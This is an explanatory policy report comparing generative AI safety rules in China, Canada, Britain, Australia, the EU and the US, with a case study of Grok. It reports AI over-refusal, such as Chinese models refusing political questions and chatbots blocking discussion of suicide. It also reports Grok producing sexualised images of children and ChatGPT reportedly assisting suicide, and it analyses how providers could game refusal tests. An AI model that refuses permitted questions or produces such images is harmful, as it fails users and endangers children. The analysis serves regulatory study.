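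An earlier version by the same committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), instructed providers to carry out an assessment when they filed, either themselves or through an outside assessor, and to submit the report. The 2025 text has no such instruction, so it doesn't show what a provider now has to submit.

Under the filing rules, a product that directly calls an already filed model only has to register with a local office, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Every launched product must show the model's name and its filing or launch number, either prominently or on its product details page, so users can check them.

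Some parts of the standard carry more weight than others. The list of risks and the test methods are in two appendices marked "for reference". The Chinese original, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), labels both 资料性, "informative". The 90% mark for acceptable output also appears in the main text, as something a provider "shall" ensure, but the 95% and 5% marks for refusals appear only in the appendix. The main text only requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and to answer all others. A provider whose model refused 94% of the forbidden questions could therefore argue that it had missed a reference value, not a requirement.

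### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups and sets a minimum number of test questions for each risk.

| Group | Risks | What it covers | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, other illegal content | 50 |
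| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, other | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Intellectual property, business ethics, trade secrets, unfair competition, other | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Physical or mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information, other | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance | 20 |

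The standard has no separate entries for several harms that other providers treat separately. Advice on suicide would probably count as a danger to health, and sexual images of children as pornography. Malware and forged documents fit only under broad entries such as "other content prohibited by laws". The 2025 version omits the 2024 version's instruction that providers watch for AI that could write malware, help create biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or copy itself.

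### What the provider has to prepare

Before the tests, the provider needs four collections:

- A library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week.
- A bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing the content of answers, updated at least once a month.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, also updated monthly.
- A bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, also updated monthly.

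The question banks must cover every language the service supports and every type of content it produces. The provider also needs classifiers that cover all 31 risks, but the standard sets no minimum accuracy for them.

The questions that a model should answer must include at least 20 on each of 13 subjects, among them China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health. A nervous provider might block all questions on these subjects. The provider of a specialised model can leave out subjects unrelated to the model's purpose, but must then include questions on those subjects among the ones the model should refuse.

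The questions a model should refuse need to cover only the 17 risks in the first two groups, with 20 questions for each. Those make up 340 of the 500 questions, and the provider chooses the subjects of the other 160. A model can therefore pass a refusal test that has no questions about stalking an ex-partner or stealing a trade secret.

In practice, the regulator may have demanded more than these minimums. According to a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline. About half of the second set concerned political ideology and criticism.

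Another weakness is that the provider may know the test questions in advance. The standard suggests building a bank of risky questions and using it to improve the model, but it does not require the provider to keep those questions out of the official test. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

### Running the tests

An assessor starts with the training data. For each type of data, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items and must find at least 96% acceptable. Software checks at least 10% of the data and must find 98% acceptable. The assessor then tests the model in four steps:

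1. Draw at least 1,000 questions from the content bank and have people judge the answers. At least 90% must be free of all 31 risks.
2. Draw at least 1,000 questions from the same bank and have keywords, classifiers or similar tools judge the answers. The mark is again 90%.
3. Draw at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95%.
4. Draw at least 300 questions that it should answer. It may refuse at most 5%.

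The model has to reach all four marks to pass the item on output safety, which also includes checks on documents and labels. The standard has no rule for combining the results of different items into one verdict. The 2024 version had one, under which a provider that failed some items met the requirements "partially" and had to explain each failure.

Both content tests use a single score for all the risks, which can hide a complete failure on some of them. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions has 20 on each of the seven violations of people's rights, which makes 140 questions, or 7% of the bank. A model that answered all 140 unacceptably and everything else acceptably would score about 93% and pass. A service could also do badly in Uyghur or English and still pass because its Chinese answers were good.

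The second step also depends on the accuracy of the grading software. If 18% of a model's answers are unacceptable but the classifier catches only half of them, the model scores 91% instead of 82%. Human review in the first step should reveal this error, but only if the reviewers are careful and independent of the provider.

### How much depends on luck

With 300 forbidden questions, a model passes if it answers no more than 15 of them. If *r* is its true refusal rate, meaning the share it would refuse of all questions of this kind, and each result is independent, then:

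chance of passing = Σ C(300, *k*) × (1 − *r*)^*k* × *r*^(300 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 15

Here *k* is the number of forbidden questions the model answers, and C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 300.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 93% | 10% |
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |

A model whose true rate is exactly at the 95% pass mark fails the test more than four times in ten, while a model at 93% passes about one time in ten. The test is good at distinguishing a 90% model from a 97% model, but it can't reliably distinguish a 94% model from a 96% model.

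The figures for wrong refusals are the same, because 5% of 300 is also 15. A model whose true refusal rate on permitted questions is 7% has a 10% chance of passing. A model whose true rates are exactly at both pass marks would pass both tests about a third of the time. The content test is more precise because it has 1,000 questions, so a model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would pass the human check less than 3% of the time.

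Repeated attempts make the refusal test easier to pass, and the standard doesn't limit how often an assessor can draw a new sample. A model that refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse would have about a 42% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An honest report should therefore include every attempt.

To be 95% confident that a model's true refusal rate was at least 95%, the regulator would have to require 292 refusals out of 300 instead of 285. But then a model with a true rate of 97% would fail more than half the time. With a larger sample of 3,000 questions and the same 95% pass mark, a model with a true rate of 93% would almost never pass, and one with a true rate of 97% almost always would. The standard allows larger samples, since 300 questions is only the minimum.

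### What the 90% mark leaves out

The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. The mark therefore measures what the model learned in training, not the effect of an output filter.

A service whose model scores 91% passes with or without an output filter. One whose model scores 85% fails even if it has an excellent filter that stops nearly all the remaining bad answers, although its users would see far fewer harmful answers than users of the 91% model with no filter.

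Testing the model by itself makes some sense, because filters fail and a deployer might use the model without one. But the standard has no second test of what users receive. For services that run on a provider's servers, it explicitly requires the provider to check what users type in, monitor inputs continuously and have staff to improve the output. It does not explicitly require an automatic filter on the answers, so an assessor following the text could approve a chatbot without one.

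The standard is less clear about which safeguards count in the refusal tests. The appendix refers to the model's refusal rate, but if an input filter blocks a question before it reaches the model, the assessor may see only a refusal. Two assessors could count such refusals differently and report different rates for the same service. They should agree in advance whether to test with the filter on, and ideally report results with it on and off.

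### Suspending users

The standard requires providers to check what users enter and to suspend service, or take a similar measure, when someone repeatedly enters "illegal and unhealthy" information. Providers must publish this rule.

The 2024 version called for measures such as suspension after three violations in a row or five in one day. The 2025 version replaces these numbers with "many times" and "a certain number of times", so each provider chooses its own limits. A provider could publish a limit of 1,000 violations a day and still comply with the wording.

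Fixed numbers can also get harmless users suspended, because filters make mistakes. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, a user who sent 100 harmless messages in a day would have about a 1 in 290 chance of suspension under the limit of five a day. With a 3% error rate, the chance would be nearly one in five. A provider with a poor filter therefore needs a higher limit or a second check before it suspends anyone.

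The assessor learns little about how the rule works in practice. Under the appendix, the assessor looks for an input check in the technical documents, confirms that the provider has published a rule, reads the records on monitoring staff, and interviews those staff. None of these steps involves opening an account and entering forbidden content until the limit is reached, so a provider that published a strict rule but never applied it could pass.

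The standard doesn't specify how long a suspension should last or what the notice to the user should contain. It requires a complaints channel with rules and time limits, which a wrongly suspended user could try.

### Models that run on a phone

The standard has separate rules for models that run on a user's own device, where the provider can't check each request on its servers. They require four main safeguards:

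- The user activates the service through an official channel before first use.
- A safety module on the device checks the model's output, using keywords or similar methods.
- The module keeps a safety log, which it can upload when the device is online or export locally.
- The provider updates the keyword list and the model, fixes security flaws, and repeatedly reminds users who haven't installed a major update.

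This is the only place where the standard explicitly requires an automatic check of output for users. The check is weak if the provider relies on keywords alone. The keyword list on the device needs only "regular" updates, with no fixed interval, and a phone that stays offline keeps its old list. The assessor checks that the update mechanism exists, but has no pass mark for how well the module catches harmful answers.

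The text doesn't limit what the log may contain, how long the device keeps it, or who can read an uploaded copy. This raises a privacy question because people may expect a conversation with a model on their own phone to stay there.

Such services are reaching the market. Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) reported in July that Apple would work with Baidu and Alibaba to offer its AI features there. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) counted seven phone-based services among the July and August filings, and the regulator listed three more for September and October. These rules depend on the provider controlling activation and updates, so they would be hard to apply to an open-weight model.

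### Censorship and safety in one list

The first group of risks includes both criticism of the state and violent crime. In the 90% score, an answer that a grader considers harmful to "the national image" counts against a model as much as one that praises a massacre. Readers can't tell from the published marks how much of a model's score comes from political obedience and how much from protecting people.

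CSET similarly noted that some risks in the 2024 version, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are widely recognised abroad, while its guidelines on China's political system and history are specific to the country's censored internet.

The test on permitted questions doesn't protect open debate either. A model that refused every question about China would normally fail, because nine of the 13 required subjects concern the country. But a model that refused only questions on Chinese history could pass, since these can make up as little as 4% of a 500-question bank. When a model answers, it has to avoid the 31 risks, so a provider's safest course is to train it to give the official account.

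Outside tests have found that Chinese chatbots refuse some sensitive questions and repeat official narratives. *Chinese AI Models Refuse or Distort Political Questions Far More* (2026) describes a study by Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton, who put 145 sensitive questions to four Chinese and five Western models. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Chinese models were more likely than the Western ones to refuse or to answer inaccurately. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots in simplified Chinese, with the accounts' location set to New York. All three strictly followed Beijing's official narratives, so the restrictions can also affect Chinese speakers abroad.

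These results match the behavior the standard rewards, but they don't prove that the standard caused it. A model trained mostly on text from a censored internet might repeat official positions even if it never had to pass a test. The researchers also chose their own questions, so a high refusal rate in their studies doesn't mean that a model would exceed the official 5% limit.

A regulator outside China could keep much of the standard after removing the politics. It would drop three risks, which are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Real threats to security, such as help with sabotage, would need a narrower rule. Two other entries, "false and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws", are broad enough to bring the censorship back, so they would need to be redefined or removed. The other 26 of the 31 risks could stay. The regulator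 should also reconsider the accuracy rule, which measures answers partly against "mainstream perception".

The paired refusal tests, the minimum samples, the monthly updates and the public suspension rule would all remain, because none of them depends on the political categories. The weighting would need more work, because the standard requires more questions on the first two groups than on people's rights, and the refusal test doesn't have to cover anything outside those two groups. With the five entries gone, the required refusal questions would be about terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography and nine kinds of discrimination. A safety test for the public would also need refusal questions about suicide methods, scams and malware.

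### Compliance and enforcement

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 products had registered locally, according to the regulator's notice. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Hundreds of providers have evidently got through the process, but the notice doesn't count those that failed or gave up. It also gives no test scores, so a model that refused 285 of 300 forbidden questions looks the same on the register as one that refused all of them.

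The government acts against services that break the rules. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), an official account carried by the state news agency, describes a campaign that began in April 2026. Its targets included models without a filing, weak filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts, and had removed more than 6 million pieces of content.

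Even at the end of August, the two registers together had only 1,843 entries, so most of those 14,000 products can't have been on them. This suggests that the campaign mainly caught services outside the system, although some may not have needed to file. A missing filing number is also much easier to prove than a drop in refusal rate from 96% to 93%. Xinhua doesn't break down the total by offence or mention any service that lost its approval for falling below a pass mark.

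The campaign prompted some companies to change their safeguards. Huawei added a check for filings and labels to its app store, which could keep unfiled chatbots off many phones. Zhipu built a system that rechecks conversations whose purpose changes over several turns. The standard's single questions may not reveal such changes. Xinhua gives no figures on how well either measure works.

CSET doubts that the government can enforce the standard's stricter rules, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration in the Chinese AI industry". It gives no examples of violations, but the standard's wording supports its point about rapid iteration. A provider must repeat its safety assessment after an "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important", so a company that releases a new version every few weeks has a strong incentive to call most updates minor.

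CSET's example of a stricter rule is the need for permission to train on personal information or copyrighted works. For personal information, the Chinese text is looser than CSET's translation. The translation requires a person's consent "and" compliance with other circumstances set out in law, but the Chinese uses 或者 ("or"), so a provider without consent can rely on another legal ground.

The government's priorities may also limit enforcement. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials hesitate to regulate chatbots too strictly because they fear China would fall behind. The Wall Street Journal report it draws on, excerpted by Magzter, mentions that 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content were removed in three months of an earlier campaign. Officials who want both rapid growth and tight control can remove content in bulk without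 slowing approval of new models.

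## Requirements in Canada, Britain, Australia, the EU and the US

The rules in Canada, Britain, Australia, the EU and the US mostly impose a duty on providers, such as taking "adequate" measures, and a regulator or court decides later whether they did enough. China's standard instead sets a score that providers must reach. A duty can cover a new kind of harm without anyone rewriting a test bank, but a provider can't be sure in advance that it complies, and an outsider has trouble showing a violation.

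| Rule | Who it covers | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: Bill C-34 | Chatbots with many users, and smaller ones the cabinet designates | A new Digital Safety Commission | C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue; C$20 million or 5% for defying an order | No, still in committee |
| England: AI standards for schools | Suppliers of AI products to schools and colleges | Suppliers and schools themselves | None | Published, but not law |
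| UK: Online Safety Act | Services where users share content or search live websites | Ofcom, the communications regulator | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | Yes |
| Australia: industry standard | Websites and apps, with extra duties for high-risk AI generators | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million | Yes |
| EU: AI Act duties for the most capable models | Companies that develop them | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
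| EU: Digital Services Act | Services that store or spread users' content | European Commission and national regulators | 6% of worldwide turnover | Yes |
| California: SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Injured users, by suing | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Yes |
| US: White House accord | Companies that signed it | Auditors the companies hire | None | Voluntary |

Where the table gives both a sum and a percentage, the higher amount applies.

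### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill defines a chatbot service as one that the public in Canada can reach online, that gives human-like answers, and that someone could use to simulate a lasting relationship. ChatGPT and Claude would almost certainly qualify, because the definition depends on what a service can do rather than its purpose. An image generator that doesn't hold conversations would not qualify, nor would an open-weight model running offline on a laptop. The cabinet would set the number of users at which the duties begin, and could also apply them to a smaller chatbot that poses a significant risk.

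The duties fall on the "operator", meaning whoever runs the service "through any means". For an app built on another company's model, that is presumably the deployer, although the wording might reach the provider as well. An operator would have to:

- take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that the chatbot communicates harmful content;
- interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone;
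- reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human or a licensed professional, manipulates users into emotional dependence, or encourages suicide or violence;
- let users flag failures, and give them a person to contact;
- send the Commission a digital safety plan and publish it.

The bill lists seven types of harmful content: intimate images shared without consent, sexual content involving children, content that leads a child to self-harm, bullying of a child, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism. The list does not include fraud, malware, forged documents or lies about elections, so a chatbot that wrote messages for a romance scammer would not breach this duty.

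The bill gives less guidance on what counts as "adequate" for chatbots than for social media. When the Commission judges a social media company's measures, it must consider how well they work, the size of the service, the company's technical and financial capacity, and whether the measures discriminate. The bill also states that social media companies don't have to limit users' expression unreasonably. The chatbot clause includes none of this, so a small company couldn't point to a clause that takes its size into account, and a user whose chatbot refuses to discuss suicide at all couldn't point to one against over-refusal. The Commission must still consider freedom of expression when it writes regulations, and an operator can defend itself by proving that it took proper care. Parliament could close most of the gap by copying the social media wording into the chatbot clause.

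It is also unclear whether an operator would need an output filter. Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires an operator to "proactively search content" to identify harmful content. An operator could argue that a classifier reading every answer is such a search, and that refusal training is enough. The Commission could reply that checking one's own product's answers is different from searching users' posts. The operator's argument is harder to make about crisis messages, since a service can't respond to a suicidal user without some means of noticing one.

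### Interrupting a conversation

The crisis clause is the strictest of the chatbot duties. The service must "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that suits the situation, is open then and lets the user talk to a person. The clause has no qualifier such as "adequate" or "reasonable". Urging the user to seek help while the chat continues, as ChatGPT did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker, would not be enough.

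A strict rule makes sense for someone describing a plan to die that night, but it could harm a person who mentions a passing dark thought and feels that no one will listen when the chatbot interrupts the conversation. The bill doesn't specify how long an interruption lasts or whether the conversation may continue afterwards, and it doesn't limit how often the service may interrupt people by mistake. An operator facing penalties for missed cases, but none for false alarms, would probably set a low threshold for interrupting.

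There is also no clause requiring chatbot operators to suspend a user who keeps asking for forbidden material, or to offer an appeal to someone they ban by mistake. They would only have to describe their own safeguards, while social media companies would have to publish a standard of conduct for their users. The Commission could add some of these requirements by regulation.

### The safety plan

In each plan, the operator must assess the risks, describe its measures, judge how well they work, and list the indicators it used to judge them. It chooses those indicators itself, so it could report the number of answers it blocked, which is as poor a measure of effectiveness as the number of accounts banned.

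Chatbot operators must report only how often users flagged something, while social media companies must also report how much harmful content was on their service. These counts will miss many of the worst chatbot answers, because a person who asked for help making a threat and got it has no reason to flag the answer.

The plan would be more useful to researchers than to the public. Operators may leave trade secrets and confidential technical information out of the published version, but they must give the Commission an inventory of the data behind the plan. The Commission could accredit research organisations to see that inventory, then order an operator to give them access to specific data. The inventory doesn't have to include the conversations, so researchers might check whether a claimed false positive rate matches the operator's records, but could not reread the answers to see whether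 the operator had labelled them correctly. Employees could also write to the Commission and ask it to keep their names confidential.

### Would operators have to tell the police?

The bill does not require an operator to report a dangerous user. Under section 58, an operator must provide the criteria, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police. An operator without criteria could apparently comply by stating that it has none. An operator that did notify the police would have to tell the Commission how many notifications it made, which agencies it notified and the circumstances. The public would normally see the number, unless publishing it could harm an investigation, but would never see the circumstances.

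Two other clauses fit this reading. Under section 17, the Commission must consult the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and the Privacy Commissioner and write guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the police. Section 128 requires a review within three years of taking effect, including a recommendation on whether Parliament should make notification compulsory. That recommendation would have little point if the duty already existed. The Commission can also prescribe measures for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Read broadly, these might include calling the police, but the review clause suggests that the government means to leave that decision to Parliament.

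The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk of death or serious injury to another person. That is a much lower bar than the "credible and imminent" risk OpenAI looked for in June 2025, and it would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge account. As the bill stands, an operator would not face a penalty just for ignoring the guidelines. This weakens the objection that operators would flood the police with doubtful reports for fear of penalties, although plaintiffs might use the guidelines to argue that a company had been careless. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on constitutional rights, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect.

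### Where the bill stands

On 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), one day of public testimony remained, and the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass.

If the bill passes, its duties would begin only when the cabinet brings each part into force by order, and most of the detail doesn't exist yet. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a Commission that hasn't been set up. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Geist reports that an opposition MP cited the government's estimate that the regulator would take 12 to 18 months or more to start operating. If the bill became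 law in mid-2027, chatbot operators might not see the first regulations until the second half of 2028.

The committee has spent much of its time on a separate proposal to ban social media accounts for under-16s, which doesn't apply to chatbots, so the gaps in the chatbot clauses may get little attention. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press in *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out.

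### England's standards for schools

England's Department for Education has written more specific expectations for companies that supply AI products to schools and colleges. Its *Generative AI* (2026), updated on 19 January 2026, often uses the word "must", but it is guidance. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, described the January 2025 version as non-statutory, and the update has no penalty either.

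The filtering section applies to products that pupils use. A product must "effectively and reliably" keep them away from harmful or inappropriate content. The Department doesn't say how many failures a reliable filter may have, but it does name the conditions in which the filter has to work:

- through the whole conversation, not only at the start;
- in several languages, in images, and despite common misspellings and abbreviations;
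- on a pupil's own phone as well as a school computer, when the pupil uses a school account;
- at a level that suits the pupil's age, needs and risk;
- with an understanding of the context, and with updates as new kinds of harm appear.

Several of these match failures described earlier, such as the misspelled names that got past Microsoft's image tool. A teacher could test some of them in an afternoon by misspelling a forbidden request or making it in the twentieth message of a conversation. Age is harder to test, because the standards don't say what a filter should allow a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old to read about sex or war.

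The monitoring section requires the product to record prompts and responses. When it blocks something, it must immediately tell the pupil and explain why, in language suited to the pupil's age. It must alert a supervisor to attempts to reach harmful content and to anything suggesting that a child may be in danger. Before the product goes live, the school must enter contact details for its safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection, and the product must confirm them. Serious alerts then go to that person within an agreed time.

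This arrangement avoids the problem general chatbots have in finding someone suitable to tell. A safeguarding lead may know the child, can talk to a parent, and can often find out within hours whether an alarming message was part of a drama assignment. It is also easy to check whether a product will start without a confirmed contact.

The weak point is the number of alerts schools could receive. If 1,000 pupils each send 20 messages a day and the product wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the school gets 100 false alerts daily. The Department wants reports that don't burden supervisors too much, but sets no limit on false alarms. In its mental health section, it also asks for products to look for signs of distress, including late-night use and phrases such as "no one will help", which adds to the supervisors' load. Products must also report how much personal and emotional information each pupil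 shares, without directly revealing what the pupil wrote. This monitoring will make some pupils safer, but it will also stop others from asking questions they would never ask a teacher.

No official body certifies the products. Teachmate (2026), a supplier that says more than 380,000 educators use its platform, published a table explaining how it meets each standard. Two of its executives had worked with the Department to develop the standards, so the company presumably understands them well, but a school would still want an independent test. The Department is working with Oxford researchers to collect invented examples of what the standards mean in practice, according to the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*.

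SWGfL's *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026) explains that all schools and colleges in England must follow the safeguarding guidance of the same name from 1 September 2026, and that the guidance requires annual reviews of filtering and monitoring. Schools therefore have to review filters whose error rates only the supplier is likely to have measured.

Britain's Online Safety Act, unlike the school standards, is enforceable law. The Department says the Act covers generative AI services that let users share content with each other or that search live websites. These services must assess the risk of illegal content, act to reduce it, and use effective age checks to keep children away from pornography and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A chatbot with neither feature can fall outside these duties, and this gap became important in the Grok case.

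### Australia's industry standard

Australia's main rule for AI generators is the Designated Internet Services standard, which the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, wrote under the Online Safety Act. The standard has applied since December 2024 and is legally binding, unlike the Voluntary AI Safety Standard described earlier.

The standard covers websites and apps, with extra duties for AI services that people could use to make high-impact material, such as explicit sexual images. A service whose controls make that risk immaterial is exempt from the extra duties, which gives providers a direct reason to build a good filter. Providers that are not exempt must assess the risk, test their models regularly for misuse and fix any problems they find. The strongest duties concern child sexual abuse and material that promotes terrorism. The standard sets no minimum detection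 rate and no limit on wrong refusals.

The Australian standard also requires providers to act against users, a duty Canada's bill doesn't place on chatbot operators. A provider's terms must forbid the most serious material and allow the provider to suspend, restrict or remove anyone who breaks them. When the provider learns of a breach, it must take appropriate action to stop it and reduce the risk of another. Because appropriate action depends on the case, the standard doesn't set the number of violations that leads to a suspension. China's 2025 standard doesn't set one either, but an Australian regulator can ask a provider to justify giving a known offender repeated warnings.

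The eSafety Commissioner used these powers in 2025 to formally warn a British company that ran several popular "nudify" sites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. People had used the sites on pictures of Australian schoolchildren. The company withdrew them from Australia that November. Users elsewhere could still reach the sites, and an Australian might do so with a VPN, but most teenagers could no longer reach them easily. Separate industry codes, in force since March 2026, require companion chatbots to keep children out of conversations that are sexual or encourage self-harm.

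### The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act

Apart from the labelling rules covered earlier, the AI Act's most relevant duties apply to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They must reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents and test the models, including with deliberate attacks. The Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act doesn't require every chatbot to have an output filter.

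Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. It lists input and output filtering, refusal training and restricted access among the measures they might use. The code concentrates on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and large-scale harmful manipulation. A developer could follow it and still have a chatbot that writes convincing scam letters. Neither the Act nor the code sets a minimum performance standard for filters or a rule for banning abusive users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

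The Digital Services Act covers bans, but it was drafted for services that publish what users post. Online platforms must suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal content, after warning them. Platforms must also give reasons when they restrict a user and provide a free way to complain. These duties protect users against mistaken bans more than any other rule in the table does. It is less clear how far the Act covers private chats, where the user publishes nothing, although OpenAI and Anthropic both issue reports under it.

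The Act also bars governments from requiring services to monitor everything they store or transmit. But platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks their design creates. X is one of them, which allowed the Commission to investigate Grok.

### State laws, lawsuits and a voluntary accord in the US

No US federal law sets general safety duties for chatbots, so states have written their own. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots but not ordinary customer service bots. The operator must have a published procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users in danger to a crisis service. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable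 steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors.

From July 2027, operators will have to report to California how often they referred users to a crisis service. Like a count of bans, a count of referrals doesn't measure how well the safeguard works. New York has had a similar law since November 2025. Its attorney general enforces the law with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, whereas in California an injured user has to sue.

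State attorneys general can also use older laws that prohibit companies from misleading consumers. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. Such cases depend partly on what the company promised, so states can punish a false claim about a filter more easily than the lack of a filter, and companies may respond by promising less.

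The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI, including documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC can require internal documents that no outside tester would see, but it has not announced a finding against either company.

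The White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments, such as those in an accord signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) gives the first dates. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start a month before anyone has settled what they should check against. Auditors also have some reason to be lenient with a company that chooses and pays them. A company that dropped out would not be fined, though it would face embarrassment.

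### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could have its chatbot, Grok, alter a photograph of a real person by typing a few words. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users had it undress children and place them in sexual positions, and puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

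That figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which extrapolated it from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images, about 100 of which were sexualised and seemed to show children. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and some of the pictures may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

Grok lacked an effective check between the request and the public post. The requests were obvious enough that a model with suitable refusal training could have declined many of them, and an input filter could have blocked edits that removed clothing from a photograph. An output filter could have compared the original and edited pictures and blocked the edited one. Hash matching would not have helped because the images were new. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI had no such filters or set them too loosely, but pictures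 that any of them should have caught appeared in large numbers. Grok also replied in public, often directly under the victim's post, which left no time for review.

X at first relied mainly on the threat of punishment. It warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). A ban might stop a user from making more images, but only after the first was already online.

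Governments reacted at different speeds. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok within days. Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act later that month. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter.

X changed Grok while these cases were under way. It first limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, which made abusers easier to identify but did not block any of their requests. About a week later, it announced technical measures to stop Grok on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. This was the most useful safeguard, and it came after weeks of public anger but before any regulator had reached a decision. Reporters found that the separate Grok app still made such edits.

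The separate app also exposed a gap in British law. The same model could produce the same picture there and on X, but Ofcom could investigate only X, because users share content there. In February it said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because of the way the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots.

In September, the British regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Those measures act on images that already exist. Ofcom's Grok case moved slowly, and the regulator was still publishing updates on it in mid-October, nine months after opening it. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom also remained concerned about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist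 content, even though X had become faster at dealing with it.

An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce the ones it had. Her case for enforcement is strong for X, since the Digital Services Act already required a platform of its size to assess the risks of a new image editor before releasing it. But the new ban also covers small websites that only undress people in photographs, and that duty doesn't apply to them. Her larger worry is that if regulators can't act effectively against sexual images of children, which almost everyone agrees should be illegal, they will find it much harder to act against content whose harm people dispute.

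## Writing a requirement that can be checked

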